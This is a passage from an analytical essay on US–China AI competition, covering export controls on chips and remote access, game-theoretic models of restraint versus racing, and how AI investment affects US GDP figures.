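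Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power available to China this way at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 12 Horingers, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The report appeared in October, a few weeks before the US government moved to restrict the practice.

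### Keeping chips from a rival

A government can improve its position in a race by slowing its rival down. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses for exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. With fewer chips, Chinese laboratories cannot train models on the same scale. Chinese firms also have less capacity to run the models they already have, which affects deployment most directly. A factory may download an excellent model for free but lack the computing power to run hundreds of agents on it all day.

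The controls applied to the shipment of chips, so a company in Beijing could still rent Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

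*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the US rule. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a license to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A supplier would need a license under this provision if it knew that a data center in Norway intended to rent 1,000 H100s to Chinese customers, but not if the number were 500. Owners cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several linked data centers.

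The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the department sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt from this requirement. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

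The Council on Foreign Relations argues for strict controls. It calculates that exporting three million H200s, a more advanced Nvidia chip, to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chan agrees that controls have slowed Chinese laboratories but thinks they are unlikely to stop them. Chan estimates that Chinese models were only "several months or more" behind in April 2026. Chinese laboratories had made their models more efficient, smuggled chips, rented chips abroad and trained on the answers of American models. The US government and American companies are now acting against some of these methods, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

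Controls can also work against the American plan to export AI. The five newly restricted countries are potential customers, and a government that sees the United States cut off another country may hesitate to depend on American suppliers.

### How China has responded

The Chinese government objected at once. On November 17 the Ministry of Commerce said that China would take countermeasures, which it did not name, if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In October the same ministry had protested against an American order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports. That order also has a downside for the United States, because those agencies can no longer use some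 of the cheapest models available.

China's more important response has been to try to make for itself nearly everything that goes into an advanced chip, which no country has done before. Chan told Congress that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chinese factories still cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, so they use older ones, which waste more chips and raise the cost of each. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

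Chan thinks American controls may speed up China's chip industry in the long run. Edelman asks whether they were a self-fulfilling prophecy that gave Chinese nationalists the upper hand in economic policy. But even before the controls, in 2014, China's government planned to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. The controls made this goal more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers a larger market, because Chinese AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia now have a strong reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve its software. Nobody can know how fast the industry would have grown without the controls, so the claim that they will backfire is plausible but unproven.

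### One contest or several?

Chan objects to the word "race" because it "flattens everything." In Chan's account, American laboratories compete mainly with one another to reach AGI, while China's leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," meaning they take AI very seriously but want it chiefly as a tool for the rest of the economy. Chinese companies compete to make AI cheap, get people to use it and build it into machines. Chan expects the United States to stay ahead in software and China to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles. China has suppliers of robot parts and factories that can use robots, and working robots produce data for training better ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* makes a similar distinction and adds that Chinese leaders are open to the idea that sharing what they have learned may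 benefit China.

Other analysts see a single race. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real stake in chip controls is the advanced AI that the chips make possible, and that people are wrong to treat the controls as a dispute about chips. Klaassen and McDonald also describe a single race, but they expect wide deployment to decide it.

The two countries' aims differ, but they also overlap. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI too, and the American plan includes exports and encourages open models. Countries with different aims can also get in each other's way. Both need advanced chips, and Chinese cloud companies are looking for customers in the same emerging markets that American exporters want. In these areas one country's gain is often the other's loss, so "race" is a fair description. The word doesn't fit most deployment at home, because American hospitals lose nothing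 when a Chinese hospital starts using AI to read X-rays.

The countries also depend on each other more than runners in a race do. CSIS notes that 286 Chinese companies have listed shares on American exchanges, and American firms build products on Chinese models. It doubts that either country could finish the race without the other's capabilities.

Some people stand to gain from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology companies Palantir and Scale AI cited the threat from China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and how both won lucrative contracts. Their financial interest is a reason to check their claims against other evidence, though it does not show that they were wrong about China.

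### What officials say about the other side

American officials often cite their rivals when they discuss AI. In the White House's Action Plan, Trump writes that "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies" and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." In the introduction, three senior advisers write that "the AI race is America's to win." Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially" and said, "We want to make sure that we keep that lead." According to Ryan Hass, who hosted the Brookings discussion, the administration often uses the race to explain why it wants more energy production and less regulation. Edelman thinks the race is more a rationalization for these policies than their main cause.

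Chinese officials give different reasons for AI Plus. The opening of the guideline, in a translation by Geopolitechs, refers to "a revolutionary leap in productivity" and a new kind of economy and society, and doesn't mention a foreign rival. But China's leaders do care about their rank. AI Plus continues a 2017 strategy to make China a global leader in AI by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute.

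Chinese officials openly blame the United States when they talk about chips. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, according to Chan. American officials use China as a reason to hurry with AI in general, while Chinese officials mostly use the United States as a reason to hurry with chips. But public statements are weak evidence of motive, and Edelman thinks the race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States.

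## What kind of game are the two states in?

Whether the United States and China could both slow down depends on how each government ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. Game theorists give each outcome a number, called a payoff, that is higher the more a player wants it. Nobody has measured these payoffs for the deployment race, so the numbers below are invented. Their order matters more than their size, because the order determines whether an agreement could last.

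### One table, changed step by step

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraining AI deployment and racing. Restraint means keeping safety rules and letting firms automate only as fast as dismissed workers find new jobs. Racing means dropping those rules and paying firms to adopt AI as quickly as possible. In each cell, the first payoff is for the United States and the second is for China.

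| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, perhaps because its exporters win customers from slower Chinese firms. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore its dominant strategy, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if both held back. Promises alone do not help, because each state gains by breaking its promise. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept silent.

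The payoff for racing alone might be 2.5 instead of 4, for example because rapid layoffs cause unrest or foreign customers avoid a supplier that has no safety rules. The United States then does better by restraining if China restrains, but still does better by racing if China races. The game now has two Nash equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone.

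In a stag hunt, each government's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to show restraint. If that probability is q, restraint is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2.5q + (1 − q), so restraint is the better choice only when q is above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither did. A mistaken story that the states are racing could come true in this way, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns.

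The worse it is to restrain alone, the more confident a state must be that its rival will also restrain. If restraining alone has a payoff of −3 instead of 0, the required confidence rises from 2/3 to 8/9. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that the fear of being exploited most strongly drives rivalries between states. A hunter who will starve without a meal today may take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated, by contrast, can wait to see what its rival does. At today's growth rates, a state can probably wait safely because a year's delay loses it little output, but waiting would be much more dangerous if output doubled every year.

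In the third game, the payoff for racing alone is 4 again, but mutual racing is worse than restraining while the other races, say −1, because two crash programs would cause a financial crisis in both countries. Each government now wants to race if the other restrains and to restrain if the other races. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward danger and the first to swerve loses. Each government has a reason to look as if it cannot turn back, for instance by committing huge sums in advance, so that the other gives way. If both do this, they both race and get −1.

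The two states may also face no dilemma. If each state's payoff from mutual racing is 3.5, both governments race and both prefer the result to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock. It is more plausible for AI deployment than for weapons, because fast adoption also benefits consumers.

| Game | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Nash equilibria (without randomizing) |
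|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | One races, the other restrains |
| Deadlock | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | Both race |

The payoffs also depend on whether a government cares about its rank. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two economies that each value their own AI capability minus some multiple of their rival's. It concludes that both would cut safety work to the minimum to go faster. If each government in the stag hunt above subtracts more than one sixth of its rival's payoff from its own, racing alone becomes better than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If each subtracts the whole of its rival's payoff, the game is zero-sum and no agreement can benefit both. A government that seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance,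 the goal in the White House's plan, may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma that it has partly created.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives the payoffs from simpler quantities. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting AGI that somebody else developed. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which stands for dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

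Suppose the rival stays at the baseline pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the expected gain is

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game.

For example, let A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

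| One country's payoff | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerates alone | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Stays at baseline alone | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 5 |

With a cost of 1, accelerating is best whatever the rival does. With a cost of 2, a country should stay at baseline if its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. In this model, that minimum probability is the gain divided by the cost.

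The paper's title refers to only one of its two results. Because the paper does not estimate A, B, x or c, it shows what would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but not that the race is one. For economic deployment, the gap between A and B matters most. If AI spreads quickly, the second country gets nearly as much as the first and has little reason to accelerate. If the leader's advantage grows by itself, as in Davidson's scenario, the gap is large and the race is a prisoner's dilemma again. People who disagree about how long a lead lasts are therefore likely to disagree about which game the two states are in.

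Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic, because in their model it would require something odd, such as the slower country being more likely to come first. But this result depends on their assumption that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so that once a rival has accelerated, holding back prevents no further harm. If the cost were instead 0.5 when one country accelerates and 3 when both do, with the other numbers unchanged, the game would be chicken. The payoffs would be 7.7 for accelerating alone, 7 for mutual restraint, 5.3 for restraint alone and 4 for mutual acceleration. The paper includes a cost that rises with the number of racers in its list of changes that would alter the game. Such a cost seems realistic for deployment, since two large economies that shed workers at once could damage world demand more than one would.

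The model also assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and see the risks the same way, and it combines the rewards of inventing AI with those of using it. The paper acknowledges that the United States may care more about inventing AI and China more about using it.

### The case for a stag hunt

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) argues that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. It describes a race as a contest for something that only one player can enjoy and that neither can stop the other from reaching. With AI, a company can exclude users, as OpenAI did when it blocked people in China, but one person's use of a model does not generally prevent another's. For instance, anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. The "stag" is partly the profit from commercial development that benefits both countries and partly the avoidance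 of mistakes, such as overestimating a rival's threat and responding too strongly.

This shows that the two countries can gain from cooperating, but not that they are in a stag hunt, because mutual restraint also beats mutual racing in a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in whether a government would still want to race if it knew that its rival would hold back. Knowing that people can share a technology isn't enough to tell which game the countries are in, because two countries can use the same model while their companies compete for a single contract to run a third country's tax system.

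Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address the missing step for superintelligence. They argue that a race to build it would risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home, so even a state sure of its rival's restraint would not want to race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, compared with two-thirds in the earlier stag hunt. The threshold is low because they assume that mutual restraint is five times as good as racing alone. That may be reasonable if racing would be catastrophic, but few governments would expect catastrophe from using AI in banks or warehouses.

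Officials may also fail to notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis describes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but it would avoid the worse result of Russia building alone. The memorandum recommended building, but left out the case in which neither country built. An AI strategy focused only on beating a rival likewise leaves out the case in which both states hold back.

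### Dasdan's five conditions

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper revised in November 2026, puts AI governance in the same family as overgrazed pastures and climate change. Dasdan diagnoses a "structural tragedy" by checking five conditions:

1. Several independent actors make their own decisions.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and those who seek an advantage harm the others.
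3. Seeking an advantage is better for each actor whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all restrained than if none did.
5. Something makes an agreement hard to enforce, such as the lack of any authority above states.

Conditions 3 and 4 together guarantee that the only equilibrium is one in which nobody shows restraint, and that everyone would prefer universal restraint. The same two conditions made the first table a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan's proof does not use condition 5 or the harm in condition 2. Earlier versions of the paper also claimed to prove that such a tragedy persists over time, but the revision treats this as a hypothesis.

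Condition 3 is necessary for a tragedy of this kind only if the actors are identical. In Dasdan's example, one player gets 2 for racing alone, the other gets 4, and the remaining payoffs are the same as in the first table. The first player would choose restraint if the second did, but the second races whatever the first does, so the first has to race too. Better communication would not help, because the first player is right to distrust the second. If either the United States or China is in the second player's position, the other's desire for restraint is not enough to prevent a race.

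Dasdan admits that condition 3 is "argued, not derived" for AI. The argument is that an actor gains a decisive lead if it accelerates while others hold back, and becomes obsolete if it holds back while others accelerate. Dasdan applies this to AI that approaches or exceeds human-level general intelligence. The argument is weaker for ordinary deployment, where a latecomer can often buy or copy what the leader uses.

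The paper also gives each problem a score, the "Tragedy Index." Dasdan grades five dimensions, one for each condition, as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). The index is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers. AI governance gets two highs and three extremes, for a score of 3,981. Climate change, bank runs and security rivalries between states each get 1,000, and hockey players' refusal to wear helmets gets 16.

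These scores depend on Dasdan's own grades and choice of scale. On a scale of 1 to 4, AI governance would average 3.6 and climate change 3.0, a much smaller difference than four to one. When Dasdan assumes that the losses from an AI race would be severe but recoverable, the AI score falls to 1,585. The index also rises with the benefit of cooperation, although a larger benefit can make an agreement easier to keep. Because the index summarizes one author's opinions about the five conditions, it is not independent evidence that coordination on AI is harder than coordination on climate change.

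### What repetition changes

Governments do not choose once. Suppose they play the first table every year, with no known end, and each threatens to race forever if the other breaks an agreement to restrain. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. A breach pays 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but 1 instead of 3 in every year after that. How much the later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. A government keeps the agreement if

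3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of getting 3 every year, and the right side is the value of getting 4 once and then 1 every year. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Even a government that cared only 40% as much about next year as about this one would keep its word.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a breach goes unseen for three years, the state that races collects 4 a year until its rival responds. The condition for cooperation becomes δ³ ≥ 1/3, so the discount factor δ has to be at least about 0.69.

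| Years of racing before the rival responds | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

A patient government might have a discount factor of 0.95, which would meet the threshold in every row. But the agreement may end for reasons unrelated to cheating. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors. If each year brings a 30% chance that a new leader or a crisis ends the agreement, the effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is enough if the rival responds within two years, but not if it takes three.

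Detection may also be uncertain. Dasdan derives the condition for an agreement to hold when each breach has some chance of raising an alarm and there are no false alarms. For the first table, the discount factor must be at least 1/3 if detection is certain, 1/2 if the chance is 50%, and 0.83 if it is 10%. Real monitoring would also produce false alarms, and under a grim trigger a single one would end cooperation for good. A threat to race for one year and then return to restraint avoids this. It is enough to deter a breach if the rival can see the breach within a year and the discount factor is at least 1/2. This milder threat is also more believable, because racing forever would also hurt the government that carried it out.

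These calculations treat each year as a fresh start, but a state that cheats on an AI agreement may keep the lead it builds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster, and finds that a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can keep its lead.

In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, both countries earn returns from the AI they already have. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, cooperation depends mainly on whether these returns are higher when both countries show restraint than when both accelerate.

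Interim returns are what a country earns from ordinary deployment. Take the earlier numbers with c = 1, a 10% chance of AGI in each round, and an interim return of 0.5 for a country that accelerates alone. If mutual restraint earns 0.3 a round and mutual acceleration 0.2, keeping the agreement is worth 9.7 and breaking it about 8.2. If mutual restraint earns 0.2 and mutual acceleration 0.3, keeping it is worth 8.8 and breaking it 9.0, so the agreement fails. So governments that expect faster deployment to make both economies richer year after year will find restraint hard to sustain, even if they agree that the race to AGI is dangerous.

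Repetition helps less if the players know when the game will end. In the last round nobody can punish a breach, so both race. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A government that believed a decisive breakthrough was a year away might think it was already in the last round.

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time may take longer to reach an agreement. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) separates bargaining over terms from enforcing them. A long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but states will also live with its terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. The United States and China might both want limits on deployment and still spend years arguing about whether the limits should apply to chips, where America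 leads, or to robots, where China leads.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a repeated race. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices brought a higher immediate payoff and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

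Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The researchers added these analyses after their predictions failed, so the findings need repeating. In any single round, both players also earned more if both chose unsafe development, unlike in the first table. But the experiment suggests that a government may respond more to its rival's latest move than to a report about long-term danger.

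### More than two players

All these tables treat the United States and China as single decision-makers. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) defend this simplification for superintelligence, arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. It is harder to defend for deployment, where millions of firms decide what to automate. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. A government can do this through law and subsidies, but firms may resist, and a legislature or court may overrule a president who promises restraint.

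Firms' payoffs also differ from their governments'. Suppose each firm that automates quickly earns an extra 1 but causes harm worth 10, which all the firms in its country share equally. With five firms, each bears 2 of the harm it causes, which is more than it gains, so it holds back. With 20 firms, each bears only 0.5 and goes ahead. A government that counted the whole harm would want all 20 to slow down. Two governments could therefore be in a stag hunt while the firms in both countries were in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, trust between the governments would not stop the firms from automating quickly.

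Company leaders have said they would prefer a slower pace. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." A player in a stag hunt would answer this way, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma would want the others to pause and then carry on alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer such a pause, which fits either game. Both were talking about developing the most advanced AI, and neither had to act on his answer. The many companies that only use AI have given no comparable sign that they would wait for one another.

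Third countries also make restraint harder. Suppose a stag hunt has three players, and restraint pays off for each only if both of the others restrain. If each of the others is 80% likely to restrain, independently, the chance that both do is 64%. That is just below the two-thirds threshold, so a government that would restrain if it faced either rival alone would race if it faced both. A country does not need to build advanced models to be the third player, because its firms can download open ones. If the United States and China both slowed automation, factories elsewhere could take some of their customers. Babic and Wong think middle powers could also help, because countries such as Saudi Arabia, France, Israel and India have energy, specialized products or skilled people that give them bargaining power. But they would have to use that power to ask for restraint, and several are trying to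 expand their own AI industries.

The two governments are probably playing different games over different uses of AI. Where one country's use of AI does not harm the other, as in hospitals, both gain by moving quickly. Competition for foreign customers is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a company gains most when its rival holds back. Safety rules could be a stag hunt if buyers avoid unsafe products, since a country that dropped its rules alone would lose sales. A government that treats them all as one race may give up on restraint where it was possible, or demand it where neither country needs it.

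## Why might each state spend more on AI than it gains?

Some of a country's AI spending is useful whichever country is ahead, such as spending on software that helps hospitals read X-rays. Other spending only helps the country keep up with a rival, and if the rival spends just as much, neither gets ahead. Economists have a standard model of this second kind of spending.

### A contest for a prize of 100

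The economist Gordon Tullock devised the model to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a favor such as a monopoly license. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the United States spends x and China spends y, the American chance is

x / (x + y)

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion. The United States then expects a net gain of 100x / (x + y) − x billion dollars.

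| US spending | Chinese spending | US chance of winning | US expected net gain | Chinese expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 67% | 41.7 | 20.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

If both countries spend 12.5, each has an even chance of winning the prize of 100 and expects 37.5 after costs. But one more unit of spending would raise a country's chance from 50% to 51.9%, which is worth 1.9 and costs only 1. Each country keeps spending more until another unit would cost more than it gains, which happens when both spend 25. Their chances are still even, but each now expects only 25 after costs. If 12.5 and 25 were the only choices, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would do better by spending 25 whatever its rival did, even though both would be better off spending 12.5.

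The formula can also describe how contestants divide a prize. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends it for market competition, where a company that spends less still keeps some customers. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh use a related rule to divide profits among AI developers. Tullock's formula suits races to invent something, too. If breakthroughs come at random, and twice as often to a country that spends twice as much as its rival, that country has a two-in-three chance of being first. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) concludes that a patent race between very patient firms is equivalent to Tullock's contest.

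### When spending exceeds the gain

In this example, both countries still expect to come out ahead, and together they spend only half of what the prize is worth. But a state can rationally spend more than it expects to gain if losing would leave it worse off than before. Suppose winning brings 50 and losing costs 50. The gap between winning and losing is still 100, so each country still spends 25. With even odds, the possible gain and loss average out to zero, so each country expects to end up 25 worse off. Dropping out would be worse, because a country that spends nothing is certain to lose 50.

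A state may also overestimate what winning is worth. Suppose two governments each spend 25 for an even chance at a prize they believe is worth 100. If the prize turns out to be worth 40, each loses 5 on average. Estimates of AI's effect on GDP run from about 1% to 45%, so a state could easily make a mistake of this size.

The more rivals compete for a prize, the more of its value they waste. Two equal rivals together spend half the prize, five spend 80% of it, and 20 spend 95%. This matters for the United States because companies there do most of the spending and compete with one another as well as with China. Total spending can rise further when rivals see what others have already spent, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests*. Three equal rivals who choose at the same time spend 67% of the prize. If they choose one after another and each sees the earlier amounts, they spend about 79%,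 and the first to choose spends the most. American technology companies announce their investment plans, so they may be in this position. If so, some overspending would happen even without a foreign rival.

### How diffusion changes the incentive

The two states are competing only for the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. If the winner gets 100 and the loser can copy enough to get 60, that difference is 40.

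| Loser receives | Contested prize | Each country spends | Each expects, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | 70 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.5 | 92.5 |

Both countries in this race benefit when the winner's technology spreads to the loser, because the loser gets more and both waste less. Measures that stop a rival from copying have the opposite effect. For example, an export control that keeps the loser from using the winner's technology increases the difference between winning and losing, which gives both governments a reason to spend more.

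All this assumes that somebody will develop the technology anyway. If it needs government funding, states may invest too little because the benefits spread to other countries. Suppose a research project costs 10 and produces benefits of 7 at home and 9 in the rival country. Neither government will fund such a project alone, because it would lose 3. If each funded one, each would receive benefits of 16 at a cost of 10. Basic research and methods for testing whether AI is safe are like this, since other countries can use published results for free. A state could therefore spend too much on getting ahead of its rival and too little on research that would help them both.

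### What GDP counts

Governments may not notice that they are overspending, because GDP rises when companies build data centers, whether or not anybody later uses them. Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up consumer spending, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports, which count toward the GDP of the country that produced them. Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so American GDP rises by $4 billion.

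If a data center that added $4 billion to GDP closes a year later for lack of customers, statisticians do not subtract the $4 billion. GDP is "gross" because it makes no deduction for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. This matters more for AI than for most investment. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes how each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last, so firms have to keep buying to get the benefit. A country that spends $10 billion replacing old chips records the same investment as one that spends $10 billion on additional chips. Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, would show the difference, but politicians rarely mention it.

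GDP also counts unsold goods. The US economy grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second mainly because firms added to their inventories, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

In Tullock's contest, a race raises each country's spending from 12.5 to 25. If each country makes its own equipment with workers and factories that would otherwise be idle, GDP rises by 12.5 in both, even though both are 12.5 worse off than if neither had raced.

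### How much AI investment has added to US growth

The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. It compared this with US railroad investment, which rose from 0.2% of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6% in 1854. The comparison is loose because the railroad figures are shares of GDP, while the AI figure is an addition to it. The Council's staff could not find an exact equivalent.

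The 1.3% does not rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, although the Council also wrote that it seemed to. Those forecasts are about how much more the country will produce by using AI, while the 1.3% comes from building it, before any gain in productivity. A boom in construction and equipment would produce such a figure even if the low forecasts were right.

AI spending adds less to economic growth than it appears to, because some of the equipment is imported. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computer equipment. They estimate that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts,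 as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so the estimate includes ordinary office computers and electrical equipment for other industries.

Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimated that technology investment made up 44% to 50% of year-on-year growth in the second quarter, depending on the definition, before subtracting imports. CSIS notes that without information processing equipment and software, the US economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Figures like these overstate how much the economy depends on AI, because without the investment there would also have been fewer imports to subtract.

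The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with data, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and semiconductors, so their direct effects on growth roughly canceled out. He did not separate out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs American workers, so AI spending's full contribution was probably above zero. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo puts the contribution much higher, at about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

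Chinn's figures fit the third quarter better, because they use revised data and account for imports. They also suggest that much of the money Americans spend on the race becomes income for the countries that supply the equipment. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues.

None of these estimates shows what Americans would have built instead. In the first data for the third quarter, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% while investment in housing fell by 3.3%. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centers squeezed out home building. Baker (2026) adds in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that firms in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than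 data centers has been falling since early 2025. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at a 13.1% rate. High interest rates and the deportation of construction workers have also held back building, so AI is not responsible for all of the decline. But any part AI did cause is a cost of the boom that the usual figures for its contribution to growth leave out.

### What GDP leaves out

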